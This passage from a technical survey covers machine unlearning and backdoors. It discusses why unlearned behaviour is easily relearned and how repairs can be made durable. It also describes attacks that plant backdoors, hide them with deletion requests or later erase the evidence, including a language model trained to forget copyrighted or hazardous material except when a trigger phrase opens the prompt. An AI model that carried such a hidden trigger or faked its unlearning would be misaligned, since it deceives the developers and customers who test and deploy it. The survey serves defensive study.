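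Unlearning changes weights so little because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Standard benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with the 0.0003 originally used to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher rate, applied only to the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. At 4 bits, this lowered the score in the fourth row from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6, but it also lowered the compressed model's score on questions about the retain set from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the same change reduced accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 35.1% to 0.2%.

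Later work has found a better balance. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning of copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge largely survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, though the models lost some general ability at 4 bits. None of these tests included a backdoor.

### Why the behaviour stays within reach

The leading explanation for relearning is that unlearning suppresses a behaviour but leaves most of the mechanism that produces it intact. A model with two weights shows why this would make relearning fast. The first weight, u, sets how strongly the model detects a trigger, and the second, v, connects that detection to the attacker's class. The triggered image's score for that class is u · v.

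Suppose poisoning has set both weights to 3, so the score is 9. Unlearning reduces v to zero, which stops the attack, but u stays at 3. If someone then takes one gradient step of size η to raise the score, v increases by η · u and the score becomes

η · u² = 9η.

In a clean model with u = 0.1 and v = 0, the same step gives a score of 0.01η. Both models had a score of zero before the step, but the repaired model relearns 900 times faster.

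Min and colleagues looked for something similar in real classifiers by mixing the weights of backdoored and repaired networks:

mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · repaired weights.

Here t is the share of each weight taken from the repaired network, with the rest taken from the backdoored one. After ordinary defences, the attack success rate (ASR) could exceed 20% once t fell below 0.5. When the repair had used the real trigger, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until t fell below 0.2. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer worked, before the weights had moved far enough from those of the backdoored network.

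*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how networks that compute logical clauses relearn an erased clause when trained on unrelated ones. This training might restore the clause by moving the weights more or less at random, or by reversing the erasure. The paper compared the weight changes during recovery with those made by the erasure. Almost all of the recovery lay along the line of the erasure, which supports reversal. Language models are far more complex than these networks, but if the result holds for them, it would explain how training on filler text could restore a model's knowledge of an unlearned novel.

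*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that unlearning in language models suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. It trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, so the model had ideal behaviour to copy. A little fine-tuning still brought the unwanted capability back, so matching a clean model's outputs doesn't guarantee that the weights have lost the capability.

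Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning text partly suppresses the wording that introduces a fact. They split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and the keyword to be forgotten, the name. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the template more than on the name, because the same template appeared in many examples. Training on other authors restored the template, and the name came back with it. Safe Unlearning's effect on the openings of harmful answers fits this pattern.

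Evidence from activations is more mixed. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared how the neurons most sensitive to the trigger respond in different networks. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

average over layers of (s_repaired − s_clean) / (1 − s_clean),

where s is the similarity to the backdoored network's activations. A clean network scores 0 and a backdoored one scores 1. Many repaired networks scored high despite an ASR near zero, so their backdoors seemed to be dormant.

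A backdoor can still be easy to restore when the coefficient is low, though. Zhu and colleagues report a rescaled version, on which a clean network scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one 0.88. For the BadNets patch, SAU scored 0.17 and BI-BAU 0.15, so both networks looked almost clean. After retuning, however, the ASR was 96.9% for SAU and 3.6% for BI-BAU.

### Making the repair last

If the problem is that a repaired model sits too close to the backdoored one, a natural remedy is to make its whole neighbourhood safe. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights θ where the loss stays low even after the worst small change ε:

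min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

FT-SAM fine-tunes a backdoored classifier this way, but it didn't prevent relearning in the retuning experiments, where attack success rates on ResNet-18 were 72% to 100%. It uses only clean images, so it stabilises accuracy on ordinary images but doesn't test how networks with similar weights respond to a trigger. A language model developer could address that weakness by applying the same idea to the forget set. Each update would need roughly one extra gradient computation.

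Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) takes a point a short way from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there on images with a reconstructed trigger, and uses that gradient to update the current weights. The update therefore removes the backdoor from a point that relearning would probably pass through. In Min and colleagues' tests, this lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. PAM depends on an accurate reconstruction of the trigger, which may explain why it did poorly in the 2026 test against triggers that resemble natural features.

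BI-BAU doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger. Like SAU, it trains on perturbed clean images with their correct labels, but it chooses perturbations that move the network's features in the direction the backdoor would. It also adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F (θ_b − θ)),

where θ_b holds the backdoored weights and F measures how much each weight matters to the perturbed images. The penalty shrinks as the important weights move away from their backdoored values. Another term holds the weights that matter to clean images in place.

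Zhu and colleagues tested these parts separately on four attacks. After retuning, plain adversarial training left an ASR of 65.7%. Adding the terms that push away from the backdoor cut this to 6.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. With the protective terms as well, the ASR was 5.5% and clean accuracy was 84.2%. This is good evidence that distance from the backdoored weights matters, though the perturbations were also chosen differently in this comparison.

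BI-BAU reduces clean accuracy more when the attacker makes the backdoor resemble the target class. Against attacks designed this way, it kept the ASR after retuning at 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. Zhu and colleagues also used different settings for ordinary attacks and for those that blend in with natural features, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to guess which settings to use. The researchers haven't tested the method on language models.

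Yoon and colleagues propose a much simpler remedy for language models, which is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. Without a repeated template, gradient ascent has to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, training on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten ones. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low. Rewording requires a second language model to write the variations, and it may protect less well against an attacker who trains on part of the forget set.

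A developer can also build later fine-tuning into the unlearning process. The idea is to simulate an update on ordinary data,

θ′ = θ − η · ∇L_ordinary(θ),

and adjust θ so that the forgotten behaviour stays absent at θ′ as well. If this succeeds, unlearning becomes invariant to that kind of fine-tuning. Each simulated update adds computation, and the protection may not extend to data unlike the data used in the simulation. The experiments on sentence form show how hard it is to predict which data will be dangerous.

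*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* avoids the old weights by training a randomly initialised network on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network learns the old one's behaviour without inheriting what unlearning failed to remove from its weights. A version that needs less computing starts from the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing, which is still a lot for a large language model. A developer using distillation against a backdoor should copy only the unlearned model's outputs on trusted text, because matching its internal features can pass the backdoor on.

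Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the unwanted material. The clean classifier and the model retrained without the novels show the best that filtering could achieve. The classifier's ASR stayed at 8.1% or less after retuning, and compressing the language model to 4 bits brought back none of the unwanted material. But filtering can't repair a finished model without retraining it, and real filters make mistakes.

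Filtering mistakes probably matter more for backdoors than for general knowledge. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned documents, a filter would have to catch about 400 to leave only 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter for hazardous biology can search for the topic, although it may also remove legitimate science. Poisoned documents may have nothing in common except a trigger that the defender doesn't know. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

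### When relearning matters

Relearning is most serious when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune or compress the model. It also matters when a company lets customers fine-tune a model online. The company could reject training data about forgotten topics, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless-looking text with the same sentence structure would be much harder to catch. They also found that LoRA training restored forgotten answers faster than training every weight.

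Someone who restores hazardous knowledge to a model may gain information they didn't have. But an attacker who can train a classifier on poisoned images already knows the trigger, and could usually plant a new backdoor with a few more images. Restoring the old backdoor, as in the retuning experiments, therefore saves this attacker only a few images. A more worrying case is an honest developer who repairs a model and then fine-tunes it on data that still contains a handful of poisoned images, which could bring back the old backdoor even if they were too few to harm a clean model.

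If a provider serves the model unchanged, users can't retrain it. The provider can still undo the unlearning by accident if it compresses the model afterwards, so it should test the exact version it serves. It should also test altered triggers, because some attacks can reactivate a backdoor without changing the weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for small changes to the trigger that make it work again. With access to the weights, they succeeded on 79% of triggered images in repaired classifiers, averaged over four combinations of network and dataset. The same search succeeded on 62% of images in clean classifiers. Much of the effect is therefore ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. The average for repaired models also includes some whose backdoors the defence had not removed.

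Min and colleagues developed an attack more specific to repaired models. It trains a small network to add a perturbation to each triggered image, so that the repaired model responds as it would after retuning. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models. They say the attack requires only queries, but its training also uses the outputs of a retuned copy, which an outsider might not have. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested a reactivation attack of this kind on traffic signs. SAU resisted it better than FT-SAM did, but networks repaired with either method made similar numbers of mistakes on the attacked images, so SAU mainly prevented the attacker from choosing which mistake the network made.

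Shankar and colleagues argue that a meaningful defence against backdoors or hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. That is a sensible standard for released weights. For a model that stays on the provider's servers, suppression may be enough if it survives compression, altered triggers and any later training by the provider. Unlearning also seems to have an advantage over ordinary safety training. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, methods that taught the model to refuse were far more vulnerable to relearning than methods that lowered the probability of the forgotten answers.

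## Can unlearning itself be used to attack a model?

Unlearning can do harm even when it works as intended, if an attacker chooses which data to remove. The AdvUA attack made robust classifiers easier to fool by deleting carefully chosen training images. Other attackers hide a backdoor in the training data, then activate it with a deletion request that looks ordinary.

### Why perfect unlearning exposes the backdoor

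The attacker supplies poisoned samples, which teach the model the backdoor, and hiding samples, which teach it to ignore the trigger. Suppose the attacker adds 400 photographs of stop signs with a white patch to a road-sign classifier's training data, with 100 labelled "speed limit" and 300 labelled "stop".

Three-quarters of the patched stop signs are labelled correctly, so the network's top prediction for a new one is "stop", and a test for backdoors finds little. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the 300 correctly labelled photographs, which leaves 100 patched stop signs, all labelled "speed limit". In Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 100 patched images were enough to create a backdoor, so retraining on the remaining data would probably create one too.

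This retraining is exact unlearning, so the backdoor doesn't come from a mistake in the method. A better approximate method makes the attack more reliable. The attacker can also spread the requests out. After 250 deletions, only 50 of the 150 remaining photographs have the right label, and "speed limit" is already the better guess.

*Hidden Poison* introduced this idea in 2022 with an attack that uses no trigger. Like Witches' Brew, the attack makes a network misclassify one chosen test image, using only correctly labelled images. It worked on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. But the attacker needed to see the model's weights, which few outsiders can do.

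*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to backdoors and to an attacker who cannot see the model or anyone else's data. When the developer retrained from scratch, one type of attack needed only 5 poisoned and 15 hiding samples. A BadNets patch needed more, with poisoned samples making up as much as 1% of the training set and hiding samples as much as 2%. Splitting the data into shards, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, made the number of samples the attacker needed grow exponentially.

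### From false labels to correct ones

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) used four datasets to test an attacker with equally little access. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over four kinds of trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples only | With hiding samples | After deleting the hiding samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB | 97.6% | 6.6% | 96.5% |
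| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 9.2% | 93.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.0% | 11.6% | 95.2% |

Clean accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point on average. Before the deletion, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors missed the backdoor when there were enough hiding samples. Alam and colleagues used only exact unlearning, though they expect approximate methods to have the same effect.

The attacker needs no access to the model but must supply a lot of data. These tests used five hiding images for each poisoned one. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the attacker contributes 500 poisoned images and 2,500 hiding ones, then asks the developer to delete the hiding ones. For WaNet, the numbers are 5,000 and 25,000, and a request to delete 25,000 images would be hard to overlook. The poisoned images also have false labels, which an inspection of the data might reveal.

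*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack, UNCLEAN, that uses neither false labels nor suspicious deletion requests. The attacker puts a faint trigger on correctly labelled images from several classes, so that the network links the trigger only weakly to the attacker's class. The attacker then asks the developer to delete clean images from other classes, which removes the competing links.

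The ASR before deletion was 27% to 28% on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger colour photographs). All five approximate unlearning methods raised it. Fisher Forgetting, which alters the weights most important to the forget set, raised it to between 88% and 93%. The smallest rise, from gradient ascent on MNIST, was to 47.6%. But a backdoor with an ASR of 28% isn't very well hidden, and some of the networks were inaccurate to begin with. The one trained on STL-10 classified only about 40% of the retained images correctly. Arazzi and colleagues also assume at one point that the attacker has the clean training data, much more than ReVeil requires.

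*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) places stricter limits on the attacker. Every image keeps its correct label, and the attacker can request deletion only of training images that they supplied. The attack added the trigger to 1% of the training images and used another 3% to hide it. For CIFAR-10, the developer then deleted 250 of the images that hid the trigger. For ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the developer deleted 150.

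| Unlearning method | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | 8.9% → 89.0% | 10.7% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 90.8% | 80.3% → 80.1% |
| PUMA | 13.7% → 87.0% | 13.8% → 80.7% | 93.4% → 80.8% | 83.6% → 70.1% |
| First-Order | 12.7% → 87.9% | 14.4% → 82.1% | 93.4% → 83.2% | 83.2% → 76.5% |

PUMA reweights the remaining data to make up for the deleted images, and First-Order uses gradient ascent on the deleted images. Both lowered clean accuracy enough for a developer to notice, but First-Order did the same when Zhao and colleagues deleted random images from a clean network.

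The hiding images clearly matter, because when First-Order unlearned the clean originals of the same 250 images instead, the ASR rose only to 36.8%. The unlearning method also contributes, because a network trained on the poison with no hiding images had an ASR of 60.7%, well below the 87.9% after deletion. Gradient ascent on the hiding images probably cancels their effect and also pushes the network away from the correct label on images with the trigger.

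The result for sharded retraining is harder to explain. By the stated percentages, the attacker supplied 1,500 hiding images for CIFAR-10, so 1,250 were still in the data after the deletion. In a separate test, a network trained with about 1,000 hiding images had an ASR of only 21.8%. Retraining should therefore have left the backdoor mostly hidden, but it worked 89% of the time. The attacker may have tailored the trigger to sharded retraining, which could account for some of the difference, but the result needs replication. The test used only two shards, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that more shards would make the attack harder.

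This attacker doesn't need to see the developer's model, but has to train substitutes that imitate it and has to supply about 4% of the training data. Supplying that much is plausible if a service trains on its users' contributions, but much less so if its data comes from a few trusted suppliers.

### Deleting the evidence

An attacker may instead want a backdoor that works at first and disappears before an audit. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, call this a revocable backdoor. They put triggers on 5% of the training images without changing their labels. After using the backdoor, the attacker asks the developer to delete a few of those images.

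On CIFAR-10, deleting 250 images with First-Order lowered the ASR from 98.4% to 25.1% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 90.1%. UnrollSGD, which estimates what the deleted images contributed during training and reverses it, lowered the ASR from 97.3% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. On ImageNet-10, the ASR after deletion was 13.7% with First-Order and 7.0% with UnrollSGD. Some of this drop in ASR would happen with any backdoor. The same deletion lowered the ASR of COMBAT, an existing attack that also keeps correct labels, from 98.5% to 46.0% with First-Order and to 17.6% with UnrollSGD.

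Exact unlearning would probably not remove the backdoor. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, so 2,250 would remain after the deletion. Song and colleagues found that poisoning 3%, or 1,500 images, was enough to reach an ASR of 89.9%. The trick therefore depends on an approximate method that removes more than the developer requested. If the developer later retrained from scratch on the same data, the backdoor would probably return, and an investigator could still find the other poisoned images.

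The attacker needs the same kind of access as in Zhao and colleagues' attack, but more data. All the poisoned images come from the target class, so 2,500 poisoned images are half of that class in CIFAR-10. A developer who keeps copies of earlier models and a log of deletion requests could also compare the model before and after a suspicious request.

### Screening requests and checking the result

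The simplest check is whether the person requesting a deletion supplied the data. Zhao and colleagues argue that valid requests should pass this test, and point out that UNCLEAN's requests are not limited to the attacker's own data. The check doesn't stop Zhao and colleagues' own attack or ReVeil. A developer could instead delete everything the requester supplied, since these attacks work only if the hiding samples are deleted while the poisoned ones remain. The attacker could get around this by supplying the two kinds of sample from separate accounts.

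Zhang and colleagues propose detecting hiding samples by examining the model's outputs on the samples in each unlearning request. They report that this works well, though less so when the developer uses shards, which also make the attack harder.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, study a related attack that needs no poisoned data in advance. The attacker claims that some training images contain noise and asks the developer to unlearn it, but the supposed corrections make the model misclassify a chosen image. Their defence looks for requests with an unusually harmful influence on the unlearned model and reverses them. They consider both attackers who know the model's weights and attackers who must use substitute models.

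Screening is less useful when the samples are harmless. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) tested an attack that uses ordinary but unusually informative images. On CIFAR-10, none of the passive detectors it tried, which look for signs of poisoning in the data, found them. Arazzi and colleagues make a similar point about UNCLEAN, whose requests contain only clean images. A developer may also have a legal duty to carry out a valid request even if it looks suspicious.

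Developers should therefore test the model again after deletion. ReVeil's detection results all come from before the deletion, when the backdoor rarely worked. After deletion, a network with a BadNets patch is an ordinary backdoored network, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. Zhang and colleagues note that repeating such a search after every deletion request takes a lot of computation, but a developer could process requests in batches and search once per batch.

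The clean-label attack is harder to catch this way. Zhao and colleagues tried STRIP, which lays other images over an input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. It could not reliably identify triggered images, even after the deletion. Fine-pruning removed the active backdoor only by badly damaging accuracy on clean images.

I-BAU did better against UNCLEAN, probably because it doesn't assume a single target class. With I-BAU, the ASR after Fisher Forgetting on CIFAR-10 was 59.4%, compared with 92.7% without it. Arazzi and colleagues tested it only as a training-phase defence, when the backdoor was still weak. I-BAU is fast, so an experiment that reruns it after each batch of deletions would take little time.

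### A language model that only seems to have forgotten

With a language model, the attacker may be whoever carries out the unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a supplier who claims to have removed copyrighted or hazardous material from a model. The supplier trains the model to forget the material except when a prompt begins with a trigger, such as "current year: 2025". A standard test of forgetting doesn't include the trigger, so the model passes.

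They tried this with NPO and RMU. The scores for the novels and news articles measure how closely the model reproduces the text, and the biology scores are accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

| Material and method | Original model | Ordinary unlearning | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, NPO | 99.7 | 0 | 0.02 | 90.7 |
| Novels, RMU | 99.7 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 67.3 |
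| News, NPO | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| News, RMU | 56.3 | 34.1 | 22.7 | 33.6 |
| Biology, NPO | 67.1% | 22.8% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Biology, RMU | 67.1% | 30.5% | 31.6% | 58.1% |

The attack worked best on the novels with NPO and on biology with RMU. It had little effect on news with RMU, where the model reproduced no more text with the trigger than a model unlearned without the attack did.

The trigger works best at the start of the prompt. Language models tend to attend strongly to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. When Shang and colleagues blocked attention to the first eight tokens, the model's score for reproducing the novels with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.14. This is good evidence that the trigger relies on attention sinks, but blocking them is only a partial defence. With the trigger, the model could still answer many questions about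 the books, scoring 40.8 compared with 55.5 before. Without the trigger, its score on these questions rose from 24.4 to 32.9, so blocking the tokens also undid some of the forgetting.

This attacker has the original model, the forget set and full control of training, which is far more access than attackers who send deletion requests have. That is realistic for a company that modifies an open model and releases the result, but anyone who can download the original model doesn't need the trigger. The attack matters more when the original is private, or when a customer relies on the supplier's claim and deploys the model where others can use the trigger. Such a customer would be safer running the unlearning themselves or having someone they trust do it.

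Shang and colleagues recommend testing unlearned models with a range of triggers and publishing the results. These tests could catch a careless attacker, but no tester can try every phrase. Even an honest supplier's model may relearn the unlearned material, so passing the tests would not make released weights safe.

### When forgotten terms act like triggers

Unlearning can also create something like a backdoor by accident. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single term from the forget set can spoil a model's answer to an otherwise ordinary question. For example, a model that has unlearned hazardous biology might fail on a harmless history question that mentions a virus.

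With RMU, for example, this happens when the model learns to connect the method's random shift in the activations with particular words instead of with dangerous knowledge. Those words then disrupt the activations even when they appear in a harmless question. Dang and colleagues argue that NPO and similar methods have much the same effect. They compare the forget set to poisoned data and the forgotten terms to triggers, although here nobody has chosen how the model responds.

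They model the disruption as small random noise with variance η in the activations. If J measures how strongly the model's output depends on those activations, the output changes by a random amount with mean zero and covariance

η · JᵀJ.

A model whose output is less sensitive to small changes in its activations should therefore be less affected by a forgotten term. Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little random noise to the activations for ordinary questions during unlearning, while training the model to respond as it did originally. They report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust without weakening the forgetting or the models' performance on other material.

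The noise model doesn't fit the comparison with backdoors perfectly. In the BEEAR experiments, a trigger moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction, whereas the noise in this model has no preferred direction. Dang and colleagues found that the shifts caused by forgotten terms were roughly centred on zero, which supports their assumption, at least for the cases they plotted.

This scenario involves innocent users who can only send prompts, so it requires no special access. Someone who guessed what a model had unlearned could cause the same failures deliberately, for example by adding forgotten terms to a document that the model reads. An attacker would choose the most disruptive terms, so random noise might protect less well against an attack than against terms that appear by chance.
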